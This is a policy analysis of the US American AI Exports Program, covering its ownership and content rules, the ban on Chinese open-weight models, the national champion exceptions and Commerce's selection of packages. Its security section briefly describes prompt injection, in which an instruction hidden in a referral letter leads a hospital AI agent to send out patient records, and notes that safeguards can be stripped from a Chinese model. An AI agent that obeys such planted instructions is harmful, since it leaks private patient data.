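| Models | The model's owner must be at least 51 percent American-owned and controlled, and must satisfy a differently worded bar on Chinese ownership. Chinese open-weight models are ineligible |

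The tests for data, security and applications add almost nothing, since every member already has to pass them. Simpson Thacher told clients that no Chinese company can provide products or services in these layers. Commerce's wording is narrower and covers only members, subcontractors and local partners. Many applications contain free software libraries (ready-made code that anyone can use), and some of the people who write them work for Chinese companies. Those companies have no contract with the consortium, so the rule doesn't seem to cover their code.

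### Chinese parts in the hardware

The hardware disclosure requirement covers a Chinese supplier "whether a consortium member or not", even though a Chinese company cannot be a member. If Commerce had meant to bar every Chinese supplier, applicants would have had nothing to disclose. The most likely explanation is that a package may contain some Chinese hardware as long as the supplier isn't a subcontractor.

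Commerce did not define "subcontractor". In ordinary business use, a subcontractor does part of the work the main contractor promised the customer, while a supplier only sells goods. A Chinese company that lays the cables in a new data center would be a subcontractor. One that sells optical transceivers, the parts that send data through those cables as light, would probably be a supplier, and the consortium could use the transceivers if it disclosed them.

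It is less clear which components applicants had to disclose. Chinese transceivers listed as a separate item in the offer plainly required disclosure. A Chinese capacitor inside an American power supply probably didn't, because the American company provides the product. The same reasoning could exempt an American company's network switch made in Shenzhen, although the switch would lower the package's US content.

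Commerce set no maximum for Chinese hardware, but the largest supplier in each layer must be a member and Chinese companies cannot join, so a Chinese company cannot be the largest hardware supplier. Commerce also considers national security when it selects packages, and it would presumably worry more about Chinese network switches than about Chinese cooling fans. Officials may want the disclosures mainly so they can ask for replacements.

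### An American model developer with a Chinese investor

For example, a Seattle company that is 88 percent American-owned and 12 percent owned by a Chinese technology group could supply data labeling, security software or an application, because the Chinese stake is far below a majority.

It is unclear whether a company with a minority Chinese shareholder may own the package's AI model. The International Trade Administration barred countries of concern, and their companies and citizens, from owning or controlling the model's owner "through a voting or ownership interest". In the corresponding passages for the other layers, it wrote "majority voting or equity interest". The omission of "majority" could be a drafting error or a decision to exclude developers with any Chinese shareholder.

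The rule's structure supports a stricter reading. A model's owner normally has to be at least 51 percent American, which already rules out a Chinese majority, and the separate ban on Chinese open-weight models covers those from developers with majority Chinese ownership. If the missing word made no difference, the clause would add very little to these restrictions. It would matter mainly for someone like the software owner in Boston, who might count as both a "U.S. person" and a Chinese national.

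The strict reading is implausible when taken to its limit, though. Almost any large publicly traded company has a few Chinese shareholders, and Commerce can hardly have meant to exclude American technology giants for that reason. The phrase "owned or controlled" also suggests more than a small holding. A sensible compromise would be to exclude a developer if a Chinese minority investor has real power over it, such as a veto over major decisions. The Seattle company would then qualify if its investor were passive. Commerce did not confirm this in its FAQs, however, so a cautious consortium would have asked the company to buy out the investor or chosen another model.

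### Chinese open-weight models

Commerce also said it would not designate any consortium with open-weight models from developers that meet either condition of the basic rule. The rules on companies alone would not cover these models, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without dealing with the developer. For example, an American company that runs one of Alibaba's Qwen models on a server in the United States has not made Alibaba a member, subcontractor or local partner.

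An open-weight model from outside China doesn't need an American owner if an eligible American company handles its deployment, integration, fine-tuning, security and support. A consortium could use a French open-weight model this way, but not a Chinese one such as Qwen. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin policy institute GPPi, also treats the ban as preventing consortia from integrating Chinese models.

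Commerce can exempt national champions from the part of the call that contains the ban. In theory, a foreign champion could ask to use Qwen in its own country, but the ban's absolute wording suggests Commerce would probably refuse.

### Fine-tuned versions

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually for a particular task. An American company might fine-tune Qwen, a Chinese model, on X-rays and sell the result as a fracture detector. Commerce did not explain who counts as the developer of such a model.

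The company could argue that it developed the detector, since Alibaba's original could not do the job. If it kept the new weights private, it could also argue that the package contained no open-weight model. Both arguments are probably wrong, because Commerce listed fine-tuning among the services an American company can perform on someone else's open-weight model, which implies that the model remains someone else's afterwards. If fine-tuning made the model the company's own, a consortium could avoid the ban with a few hours of extra training.

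More extensive changes are harder to classify. The coding company Cursor used Kimi, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, to build its Composer 2 product, as Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reported. An American company may do so much of the training that calling the model Chinese makes little sense, but Commerce set no threshold. The ban probably doesn't cover a new model that was trained on Qwen's answers but doesn't use its weights.

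Some evidence suggests that a parent model's behavior can survive fine-tuning. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* reports that the China Media Project, a research group, studied a Ugandan chatbot fine-tuned from Qwen-3 for local languages and found that it repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China. This is only one chatbot, and a political slant may matter little in a fracture detector, but the finding gives Commerce a reason to consider which parent model a product is built on.

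It can be difficult to tell whether a model is derived from a Chinese one. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, has more than 100,000 derivatives of the Chinese model Qwen, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026). Developers can rename a model and build it into other products without mentioning its origin, so a consortium could include a derivative of a Chinese model by accident. Commerce required consortia to specifically disclose Chinese hardware but didn't ask for a model's history.

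### A telecom operator with Huawei equipment

Under the basic rule, a company's eligibility depends on where it is based and who owns it. An American consortium might want a local telecom operator to connect the hospitals in its X-ray package. The operator would not be disqualified for already running equipment from Huawei, the Chinese network supplier. An operator owned by a Chinese state company would be ineligible even if all its equipment were American.

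Whether the consortium has to disclose the Huawei equipment depends on what it is selling. If the hospitals keep their existing internet connections, the equipment is arguably not part of the package. If the consortium sells them a private network that runs through Huawei switches, networking is part of the hardware layer. The operator could claim to be the provider because it bought the switches years ago, but disclosing them would be safer.

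Maintenance could cause more trouble, because if Huawei's engineers look after the switches under a contract with the operator, Commerce might regard Huawei as a subcontractor and refuse to designate the package. Even without such a contract, officials assessing the package's cybersecurity could object to sending patients' images over the network. The consortium might then need to encrypt the images so that the network equipment couldn't read them, or choose another operator.

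### How widely American companies use Chinese models

The ban on Chinese models matters because many American companies appear to use them. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report that found Chinese open-weight models already in wide use across the American economy, at both startups and Fortune 500 companies (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). The chairmen examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (the maker of Cursor), but three companies are too few to show how common the use is. They also found much of the use hard to track.

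Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on American infrastructure, and an assistant built on them handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). But Airbnb said that most of its AI work runs on American models, Outlook India reported.

Broader figures are less reliable. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimates a roughly 80 percent chance that an American startup pitching with open-weight models is using Chinese ones, according to the newsletter Memorandum. His estimate excludes startups that use closed models. Memorandum also reports that Chinese open models account for nearly 30 percent of queries in some weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to more than 400 models. OpenRouter's customers aren't a representative sample of American business,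 but both figures suggest that Chinese models are a normal choice for developers who want open weights.

A company that uses Qwen outside the export package can probably still join a consortium. The ban most naturally reads as covering models in the package, so Airbnb's use of Qwen in customer service wouldn't matter if Airbnb contributed a different product. An imaging company could presumably write its software with a coding assistant built on Kimi, because the assistant isn't part of what the hospital buys. If the exported product contains a Chinese model, the company needs a separate version for the program. The House committees warned that replacing a model's derivatives can take months, so a company that began only when the call opened might not have finished before the deadline.

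Companies that want to join also have to check their partners' products. Simpson Thacher advised companies to examine their own and their contractors' links to Chinese technology, and expected effects across the industry, even on companies that never join. Some companies may drop Chinese models early so they can still apply later.

Consortia could soon face other pressure to avoid Chinese models. The House report makes 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*). Another is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components in an AI product, which would help a consortium find out whether a supplier's model was derived from Qwen.

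### Security and cost

Part of the security case concerns how the models behave. Agents based on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek are 12 times more likely than those based on American models to follow malicious instructions, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. An attacker might hide such an instruction in a referral letter and get a hospital's AI agent to send out patient records. The figure covers only DeepSeek, so it is weak evidence about Qwen or Kimi. The House committees also warned that ordinary tests may not reveal differences in how Chinese models behave.

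The worry about sending data to China is weaker for open-weight models. A hospital that runs Qwen on its own servers doesn't have to send Alibaba anything, and Airbnb uses Qwen through American service providers. The ban also doesn't keep dangerous models away from attackers, who can get them regardless of what American consortia sell. The House committees reported that anyone can remove the safeguards from a powerful new model by the Chinese company Zhipu for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

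The committees' other main concern was dependence. Some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licenses, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. A buyer could keep running weights it had already downloaded but might have to pay for later versions or do without them. The chairmen compared this with small American carriers' reliance on Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese equipment maker. A House committee warned about both companies in 2012, but the carriers kept buying their affordable equipment, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it.

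The objection to excluding Chinese models is that buyers lose some of the cheapest and most adaptable models available. The chairmen accept much of this. In a July letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), they acknowledged that Chinese open-weight models can offer competitive capabilities at lower cost. Their November report found that the United States had no open-weight alternative that matched them on price and performance. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had called Qwen "fast and cheap" a year earlier, according to The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025).

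How much a cheaper model lowers a package's price depends on the model's share of that price. In the hypothetical $100 million X-ray package, the model cost $12 million. If a version based on Qwen cost $4 million, the whole package would be 8 percent cheaper, which might decide a close competition. The percentage saved would be much larger for a customer that already owns its servers and wants only a model and an application.

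Commerce banned Chinese open-weight models for every use, though a narrower rule was possible. In the same letter to DoorDash, quoted in Eastern Mirror's *American company faces China AI scrutiny*, the chairmen favored "appropriately tailored safeguards" for sensitive and high-risk uses, together with stronger American alternatives. Under the ban, an offline Chinese model that sorts hospital invoices is ineligible, while a Chinese network component may be acceptable if the applicant discloses it, a difference that is hard to justify on security grounds alone.

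The ban makes more sense as a condition for government promotion. American diplomats could hardly recommend a package as an alternative to Chinese AI if its model came from Alibaba. Companies can still sell products based on Alibaba's Qwen models abroad without the program's help, subject to ordinary law.

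## What foreign companies may do, and the exception for national champions

Companies from countries such as South Korea, France or Canada can join a consortium, and Commerce did not limit how many. A common summary is that they can take part if they meet a 51 percent US-content requirement. Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Opens 'AI Export Program' to Foreign Firms*, a South Korean news report, listed that figure among the restrictions on foreign companies.

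The summary is inexact because the content test applies to a package's hardware as a whole, not to each company's share. A Korean server maker whose products have only 20 percent US content can join if the rest of the hardware has enough US content for the package to pass. The test does not apply to a French company that sells only software.

A separate 51 percent rule for AI models applies to companies, based on who owns them. A model developer in Ohio owned by a Japanese group would fail this rule even if Americans did all the work.

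### What an allied company can supply

The restrictions depend on the company's role in the package. For a company with no ties to a country of concern, they are:

| Role | Is it open to a company from an allied country? |
|---|---|
| Anchor member | No, not even through an American subsidiary |
| Data, security or applications | Yes, including as the largest supplier |
| Hardware, but not as the largest supplier | Yes |
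| Hardware, as the largest supplier | Only under the national champion exception |
| Proprietary AI model | Only if Americans own and control at least 51 percent of the model's owner, or under the exception |
| Open-weight AI model | Yes, if a qualifying American-owned company deploys and supports it |

European companies could fill several of these roles. GPPi found some enthusiasm for the program among the European companies that answered Commerce's 2025 request for information, including the software company SAP, the industrial group Siemens and the network suppliers Nokia and Ericsson. SAP or Siemens could be the largest supplier of applications in a package for Brazil without special permission. Nokia could provide all the networking in the hypothetical X-ray package, because the networking is worth $10 million and the American cloud company supplies $28 million of the same layer.

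The International Trade Administration's call allows a foreign company to be the largest hardware supplier only "in exceptional cases". This limit is easy to miss because it is in the passage on national champions, and the part on content and ownership has no rule against such a supplier.

This limit and the content test can give opposite results. Suppose a Korean company has a subsidiary that builds servers in Texas with 80 percent US content. Those servers help the package pass the content test, yet the company needs an exception if it is the largest hardware supplier. An American company that builds its servers in Malaysia needs no exception, but its servers make the content test harder to pass. Commerce didn't define "foreign enterprise", so the Korean company could argue that its Texas subsidiary is American. However, Commerce looks at the ultimate parent company for anchor members,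 and it might well do the same here.

Asia Business Daily suggested that the Korean companies Samsung and SK hynix might become national champions in hardware. They may seldom need that status, because much of what they contribute to AI hardware is memory inside other companies' accelerators and servers, so they can profit from a package without joining the consortium.

### Who owns the model

A proprietary model is one whose owner keeps the trained parameters private. Under the call, "U.S. persons or entities" must own and control at least 51 percent of the company that holds such a model's intellectual property, wherever the company's offices and engineers are.

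A California developer that is 55 percent owned by Canadian and Japanese investors can pass the tests for an anchor member and lead a consortium if it has no parent company, but it can't supply its own proprietary model. The national champion exception would hardly help, since the developer's home country is the United States. A Paris developer with 60 percent American ownership could supply its model for any market if Americans also control the company. It would probably fail the control requirement if its French founders had kept most of the votes.

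Commerce didn't say how far to trace ownership. A French group could put its model in a company owned by a Delaware holding company, which is a US entity in the ordinary legal sense. If Commerce looked no further than the holding company, the rule would be very easy to avoid. Commerce probably would look further, but the ultimate parent is mentioned only in the anchor test.

Ownership could be difficult to prove, even for an honest applicant, because the shares of a large listed company change hands every day, often through funds with investors in many countries. The Department of Commerce FAQs don't explain what evidence is enough.

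### The open-weight route

An open-weight model from an allied country doesn't need American owners if a qualifying American company deploys and supports it. For example, an American cloud company could train a French open-weight model further on X-rays, run it for a hospital and fix any problems.

Commerce placed no geographical limit on this route, so the cloud company could offer the same French model in France, Morocco and Indonesia.

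Under this route, the American company does the work that customers pay for, and the developer may receive nothing if its license allows free commercial use. A developer that charges for a license could earn more, but it has to join the consortium if it becomes the largest supplier in the model layer. This would happen if, for example, it received $7 million of the hospital's $12 million model budget and the cloud company received $5 million. A foreign developer should be acceptable in that role, because Commerce set no separate limit on foreign leadership in this layer once a package meets the ownership rule or its open-weight alternative.

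It is less clear how much the developer may do itself. A hospital might reasonably want the people who built the model to handle difficult technical problems. Commerce listed support among the American company's functions, so the safest arrangement would be for that company to take responsibility for all support and hire the developer as a subcontractor. Commerce also left "open-weight" undefined, and some developers publish their weights under licenses that restrict commercial use. A consortium would need permission from such a developer, and even with that permission it couldn't be certain that Commerce would treat the model as open.

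### National Champion Enterprises

The call defines a National Champion Enterprise as a foreign company that Commerce allows to be the largest hardware supplier in a package, to provide the AI model, or both. Although "national champion" usually means a large company that its government favors, the call's definition requires neither size nor government backing, so a startup with 30 employees could qualify.

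The exception can lift the rule on who owns the model and the hardware provisions, including the 51 percent content test. The rules on the anchor member, the five layers and countries of concern still apply.

The Commerce Secretary decides whether to grant the exception, after the same consultations as for any other package. A consortium that wants it should name the company and explain in its national interest statement why including that company would advance American interests. Commerce gave no examples and didn't explain what makes a case exceptional. The strongest argument would probably be that the buyer is likely to choose a Chinese supplier if the package has no supplier from the buyer's own country.

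A company can be a champion only in packages for its home country. Commerce didn't define "home country", so it's not entirely clear how the limit applies to a company incorporated in the Netherlands and run from Paris. The limit also fits awkwardly with the call's option to aim a package at a regional bloc. A French company apparently couldn't be the champion in a package for the whole European Union, so the consortium would need one package for France and another for the other 26 members. A package for France also couldn't combine a French model with a Korean company as the largest hardware supplier, because France isn't the Korean company's home country.

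The exception could be broad within a single country. Read literally, it would let Commerce approve a package for South Korea with mostly Korean hardware and a Korean model, as long as an American company led the consortium. The Secretary would presumably ask what American exporters would still sell as part of such a package.

### A French model in France and Morocco

Suppose a French developer with mostly French shareholders has a proprietary model that finds fractures in X-rays. An American-led consortium wants to use it in the $100 million hospital package, and the model accounts for $12 million of that total. GPPi gives a similar example: the French AI company Mistral provides the model for the French market, and American companies supply the hardware and other layers.

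For hospitals in France, the consortium can ask for the exception. The American anchor names the developer as a proposed national champion and might explain that French hospitals are reluctant to depend on a foreign model for diagnosis. If the Secretary agrees, American officials can present the package to French buyers. If he refuses, the consortium can submit a revised proposal with an American model.

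For hospitals in Morocco, the exception isn't available. It would make no difference if Moroccan doctors already used the developer's products, or if the health ministry asked for the French model by name. The developer would have these choices:

- **Publish the model's weights.** An American company could then deploy the model in Morocco, but the developer would lose much of its control over who uses it.
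- **Sell a majority stake to Americans.** The model could then go into packages for any market, though few companies would change owners for the sake of this program.
- **Supply a different layer.** The developer could contribute the application that displays the X-rays, with an American model behind it.
- **Sell to the hospitals without the program.** The call doesn't restrict ordinary business.

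The developer might also try to build its model into the application and describe the whole product as part of the application layer. The consortium would then add an American model for some other task, such as drafting the doctor's report. This probably wouldn't work, because Commerce applied the ownership rule to "any entity" that owns a model's intellectual property and made no exception for models inside applications. Read strictly, though, the rule would also exclude much foreign software, because many applications now contain small models of their own. A German accounting program could be excluded because of the model it uses to read invoices. Commerce doesn't seem to have intended this, since it opened the application layer to foreign companies, but it did not distinguish between a model and an application that contains one.

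### American "national champions"

In November 2026, the Trump administration planned to name more than two dozen American companies "national champions," including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Stan (2026) in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*. The aim was to help them win business abroad against Chinese rivals.

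None of these companies could be a National Champion Enterprise under the call, because that term applies only to foreign companies. An American company that meets the ordinary rules doesn't need the exception.

The Journal may have been describing the program's first selections. It expected Lutnick to announce the list within about a week and mentioned packages of American chips and models. Commerce named the first packages the day after the report. But in an article on Salesforce's selection three days later, Stan wrote that Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic were "reportedly set to be named" national champions, as if that announcement were still to come.

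### Why Commerce might want foreign champions

When Commerce asked about national champions in its request for information, the National Foreign Trade Council answered that consortia should sometimes include them. It warned that if a country's leading companies were excluded, they might campaign against American technology in their own country and leave an opening for less trusted suppliers. The council's support is somewhat persuasive because it represents American exporters, who would have to share the revenue with these companies.

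Many governments also want more control over the AI they use, a goal usually called AI sovereignty. In February 2026, delegates from more than 100 countries adopted a declaration that defined it as "complete independence" from foreign technology platforms, according to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026). The Trump administration has argued that real sovereignty means owning and using the best technology available. CNAS finds this argument unpersuasive and recommends treating proposals with credible local partners more favorably.

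Its main example is Honduras, where the California company MeetKai worked through Hondutel, the state telecom operator, and gained government access that it would have struggled to get alone. The example is good evidence for using local partners but weaker evidence for the exception, because an operator in Hondutel's position could be a local implementation partner under the ordinary rules. The exception matters only when the local company provides the model or most of the hardware.

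Events during the application period strengthened the argument for domestic models. On June 12, Lutnick sent a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the government restricted foreign access to the company's most advanced models. *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI* (Hsiao, 2026) called the letter the most aggressive federal intervention so far against a leading generative AI company. European and Canadian leaders were alarmed that American regulators could cut off projects abroad without warning, Martindale reported in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (2026). The government later lifted the restrictions, according to GPPi.

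A French hospital with a French model would have been less exposed to such an order. But it would still have depended on American companies for chips, cloud services or security software, and Washington can restrict those too. A national champion therefore protects the buyer only partly, and a government that wants complete independence would probably still find the package unacceptable.

The exception can also increase expected American sales by improving the chance of winning a contract. If an all-American version of the hospital package has a 30 percent chance of winning the $100 million contract, its expected sales are $30 million. With a French model, American companies would supply $88 million of the package, so their expected sales would rise if the French model raised the chance of winning above about 34 percent. If a French company instead replaced the $28 million of cloud services,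 the chance would have to rise above about 42 percent. These figures are invented and leave out later sales and political influence, but they suggest that a national champion is often easier to justify in the model layer than in cloud services.

### Too little for allies, or too much for rivals

Allied companies have reason to find the exception too narrow, because a national champion usually has good contacts in its own capital already and would gain most from American diplomats' help in other countries. Samsung told Commerce in December 2025 that production by allies could help an American-led stack "meet global demand", according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung, SK Express Intent to Join Trump’s AI Export Strategy*. Samsung also supported the proposed "trusted partner" status, with priority for foreign companies that had long invested and created jobs in the United States. SK Group argued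 that companies already worked together as a "de facto consortium" and warned against formal, exclusive groups that could shut allies out.

Asia Business Daily later reported that the April call seemed to reflect some of this advice. That is possible, but Commerce had raised the idea of national champions before either company commented, and it didn't adopt the trusted partner status that Samsung wanted. The two companies can supply hardware in any market, but they can't be the largest hardware supplier in markets outside South Korea.

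Some American think tanks also wanted a larger role for allies. ITIF's *Comments to International Trade Administration Regarding the American AI Exports Program* (2025) recommended joint financing and coordinated projects with partner countries. It also proposed that the United States and France together promote the open-weight models that Nvidia and Mistral had developed, in markets where China was pushing its own. The home-country limit doesn't rule this out, because the models could use the open-weight route. But an American company would have to deploy and support them, and the call gives the French government no role.

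The home-country limit has a plausible purpose. The trade council's worry about hostile lobbying applies mainly where a national champion has political influence, usually in its home country. In Morocco, a French model is a foreign product that competes with American ones, and American developers could fairly ask why their government was promoting it. The limit is harder to defend if the only serious competitor is Chinese. A French model on American hardware would then advance most of Trump's aims, but Commerce could approve it only if the model's weights were open.

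Others may find the exception too generous even in the champion's home country. American officials could introduce a French developer to French buyers while OpenAI or Anthropic was trying to sell to them. The developer could then use revenue from those sales to compete with American companies in other countries. The trade council supported including champions only if this didn't create or prolong barriers to American products. CNAS (2025) wanted to admit selected treaty allies and their companies on a reciprocal basis. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* calls more generally for "new provisions to protect American business" in the administration's AI export programs.

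Commerce wrote no such condition into the exception. A French champion could benefit from American promotion while French public buyers continued to favor domestic suppliers. The Secretary can weigh this when he decides whether an exception is in the national interest, and Commerce can also promote an all-American package in the same country. But both safeguards depend on his judgment, and GPPi worries that such broad discretion could allow cronyism. The risk may be greater here than elsewhere in the program because Commerce did not define which cases are exceptional enough to qualify.

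No foreign government seems to have responded publicly to the exception. GPPi advises European governments to consider how to promote their own strong companies as consortium members, and to decide which layers they are willing to buy from abroad. It also warns that the program could tie national champions more closely to American supply chains. A French developer that sold its model mainly through an American-led package might come to rely on its partners' cloud services and sales staff, even while French hospitals saw it as the independent choice.

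## How proposals are judged, and the first 33 packages chosen

The Secretary of Commerce decides which packages the government will promote, in what Commerce calls a national interest determination. The call lists the main considerations but lets him weigh them differently for each proposal.

### The national interest determination

The Secretary must consult the heads of the State, Defense and Energy departments and of the White House science office before choosing. The call doesn't make entirely clear how much consultation each proposal gets. The International Trade Administration promised in one part to consult all four, but in another to consult them "as appropriate to the issues presented", which might let officials skip the Department of Energy if a package raised no energy questions.

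A proposal first has to meet the eligibility rules, including those on countries of concern. Commerce then considers four things:

1. Compliance with the program's requirements.
2. Potential to advance the goals of Trump's order, chiefly American leadership in AI and less dependence on adversaries' technology.
3. National security, including export controls, the likely users and uses of the package, and cybersecurity.
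4. The design of the package's cybersecurity and how well it fits American standards.

For cybersecurity, Commerce named two publications by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The NIST Cybersecurity Framework is a general guide to managing cyber risk, and Special Publication 800-53B lists the minimum security controls for federal computer systems. A consortium may use comparable frameworks that suit its target market, so a hospital package for France could presumably follow European standards. Cybersecurity also comes under national security, so a weakness in it can count against a proposal twice.

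Commerce may give a factor more weight in one proposal or market than in another, and may adjust the weights to suit its own view of the national interest. It does not rank proposals by a fixed scoring formula, and no single factor is necessarily decisive. Including the national interest is circular, because officials are supposed to use the weights to work out what the national interest is.

None of the four considerations is about price, expected sales, American jobs or the consortium's finances. Officials can take these into account when they ask whether a package would advance Trump's goals, and Commerce wrote that markets with demonstrated demand generally make for a stronger case. But a consortium could win designation without showing that anyone wanted to buy its package. The Advocacy Center, Commerce's older office for backing American bids, does consider the dollar value of the exports.

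Commerce can designate any number of packages. It promised that "any proposal determined to be in the national interest will be designated", so proposals don't compete for places. If two American groups offer rival X-ray systems to Moroccan hospitals, the Secretary can choose both. Commerce also wrote that the call doesn't oblige the government to designate any proposal. The two statements are compatible if the promise applies only after the Secretary finds that a proposal is in the national interest.

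### Reasons for refusal

In its FAQs, the Department of Commerce lists four areas of concern that may explain why it turned down a proposal. These match the four considerations, and the department gives examples for two of them. A consortium may have been unable to affirm that it met the ownership rules, or individuals associated with a member may be "under criminal investigation or indictment related to compliance with export controls".

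The second example is broad. An investigation can end without charges, and Commerce did not explain how close an individual's association with a member must be, so a former sales manager at a networking supplier might count. Investigators often keep their work secret, so an anchor may be unable to learn of an investigation before applying. The risk grows with the size of the consortium, because each new member brings its own staff and history.

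Commerce has good reason to be cautious, because American officials would look foolish if they recommended a server maker to a foreign government while prosecutors were preparing to charge its executives with smuggling chips. But Commerce wrote only that designation "may not be" in the national interest in such a case, so the Secretary could still approve a large consortium in which one minor member had a problem.

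Export controls were an awkward subject when Commerce announced its first selections, which included a package led by the chip designer Nvidia. The department released a new rule on AI chips the same day. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described the rule as the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, whom she called Nvidia's former chief executive. Dille (2026), in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*, reported that two weeks later Huang was back in the post and due to testify before Congress, and the company had expanded its export-control and national security programs.

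A scandal and a new rule don't mean that anyone at Nvidia was under criminal investigation, so Commerce's example may never have applied. The selection shows that Commerce was willing to promote a company's products while tightening controls on the same kind of product. The two policies are compatible, since Commerce can want more American chips in allied countries and fewer in China. But foreign buyers might reasonably ask whether a later rule could affect their orders.

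An unsuccessful consortium may submit a revised proposal with a concise explanation of the changes. Commerce promised to notify unsuccessful applicants but did not promise to give them its reasons. If it rejected the hypothetical X-ray package, the cause could be the hardware's low US content, the local telecom operator's Huawei equipment, or doubts about how the software protects patients' records. Unless officials tell the anchor which it was, the consortium may replace an acceptable partner and leave the real problem in place.

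The call includes no appeal procedure. An applicant might try to challenge a refusal in court, but a judge would have little to measure the decision against because the weight given to each criterion can change with each proposal.

### The case for discretion, and the risk of favoritism

Commerce has practical reasons to avoid a formula with fixed weights, which would treat packages alike even when their risks are very different. Officials may care most about cybersecurity in a package for a foreign defense ministry, and about a likely sale by a Chinese competitor in one that advises farmers on crop disease.

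A published formula would also encourage applicants to design packages to score well. The US-content test already allows this to a small extent, since a consortium that falls short may be able to reach 51 percent by adding American generators. And some relevant facts may be secret, such as intelligence about a buyer's links to the Chinese military.

The objection is that outsiders can't tell good judgment from favoritism. Suppose officials score each of two packages out of ten on two of the considerations, and a package needs an average of 7 to win designation. Commerce uses no such system, so the scores, weights and threshold are invented.

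| | Policy goals | Cybersecurity | Average if goals count for 70% | Average if cybersecurity counts for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package A | 9 | 5 | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| Package B | 5 | 9 | 6.2 | 7.8 |

Officials could approve either A or B and refuse the other without changing any scores. If they gave cybersecurity more weight, outsiders couldn't tell whether they did so because B was meant for a defense ministry, which would be sensible, or because B's anchor had friends in the administration.

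The public can see which packages Commerce has chosen, because the menu is meant to be public, but not most of the information the department used to choose them. Applicants may mark commercial information as confidential, and the department intends to protect it as far as the law allows, including from requests under the Freedom of Information Act, the main law on public access to federal records. Commerce may share proposals with other agencies and with contractors that help in the review, but competitors and journalists would normally see only what it releases.

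Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a consortium would be reluctant to describe its prices and security arrangements if rivals and hackers could read them. But Commerce could publish a short explanation of each selection and the number of proposals it refused for each reason, without revealing a company's secrets or adopting a formula for its decisions. Congress and the department's inspector general can also ask for records the public can't see, although these checks usually come after the decision.

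Because the number of packages isn't capped, favoritism does less harm than it would in a contest for one contract, since a well-connected company doesn't take a place from a better one. But it can still gain an advantage over a company that Commerce wrongly refuses. A weak package would also carry the government's recommendation, and foreign buyers might assume that officials had examined it carefully.

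These concerns predate the call. In November 2025, Axios' *Commerce extends Trump's AI exports program deadline* (2025) reported that the program's benefits could give approved companies an edge in the global AI race, and that some in the industry had complained of a lack of clarity. GPPi, a Berlin policy institute, later raised the possibility of cronyism. These are reasons to want more openness, but they aren't evidence that Commerce has favored anyone.

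### Seventy-eight applications

Commerce received 78 proposals. David Fogel, the Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Global Markets, told a congressional hearing in July that the total was "probably three times" the department's internal estimate, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). That implies an estimate of about 26, fewer than the 33 packages Commerce designated in November.

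Fogel said that the applicants included major AI companies as well as small and medium-sized businesses, but he gave no breakdown. The large total of 78 proposals suggests that the five-layer requirement and the cost of forming a consortium deterred fewer companies than they might have. However, one company can take part in many applications, so the proposals could come from a much smaller number of leaders.

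On July 6, 2026, the International Trade Administration promised to review every application fully under the criteria it had already published (*Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports*). The Secretary would make the final decisions after consulting the other agencies. The statement gave no new date for those decisions.

### How long the decisions took

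Under the call, officials first check whether a proposal is complete, and may ask for clarification before they decide that it is. They then review its substance with the other agencies. The International Trade Administration set a target of 14 business days for the first stage and 60 calendar days for the second. Another passage in the call gives the first target as "14 days", but Commerce's FAQs specify business days.

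For a consortium that applied on the last day, the dates would be:

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Application | June 30 |
| Target for the completeness check | July 21 |
| Target for the decision | September 19 |
| Public announcement | November 16 |

The July date allows for the Independence Day holiday. Under the target, the last applicants should have had an answer within 81 days of the window closing. Commerce announced the first packages 139 days after the window closed, 58 days after the target date.

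The delay may have been shorter for some consortia, because the 60 days begin only when Commerce considers a proposal complete. A decision on November 16 would have been on time only if Commerce considered the proposal complete on September 17 or later, at least 79 days after the deadline. This could easily have happened to a few applicants with missing ownership records, but it is hard to believe it happened to all 33.

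Commerce may also have told some companies privately before the announcement. Armada (2026), a San Francisco infrastructure company, announced on the evening of November 16 that Commerce had named it a "priority team leader" that day. The phrase presumably means an anchor member, though the call doesn't use it.

Early applicants had more reason to be disappointed. Commerce had said it would consider proposals on a rolling basis, and a complete proposal filed on April 1 should have had a decision by about June 20, before the window closed. If the anchor heard nothing until November 16, it waited 229 days. In that time, chip prices can change, a newer model can replace the one in the proposal, and partners can lose interest.

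The unexpected number of applications probably explains part of the delay. Each proposal covers five layers and may include dozens of companies whose ownership officials have to check. IANS reported that officials at the July hearing also raised concerns about a shortage of commercial diplomacy staff at the Commerce and State departments, but this is weaker evidence about the delay because the discussion wasn't specifically about the people who review proposals. The late decisions broke no binding deadline, since Commerce had stated only what it "intends" to do.

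### Why 33 of 78 is not an acceptance rate

Commerce chose 33 of the 78 proposals, or 42 percent, in the first group it named. The other 45 may include proposals that officials are still reviewing as well as ones they have refused, so 42 percent may not be the final acceptance rate.

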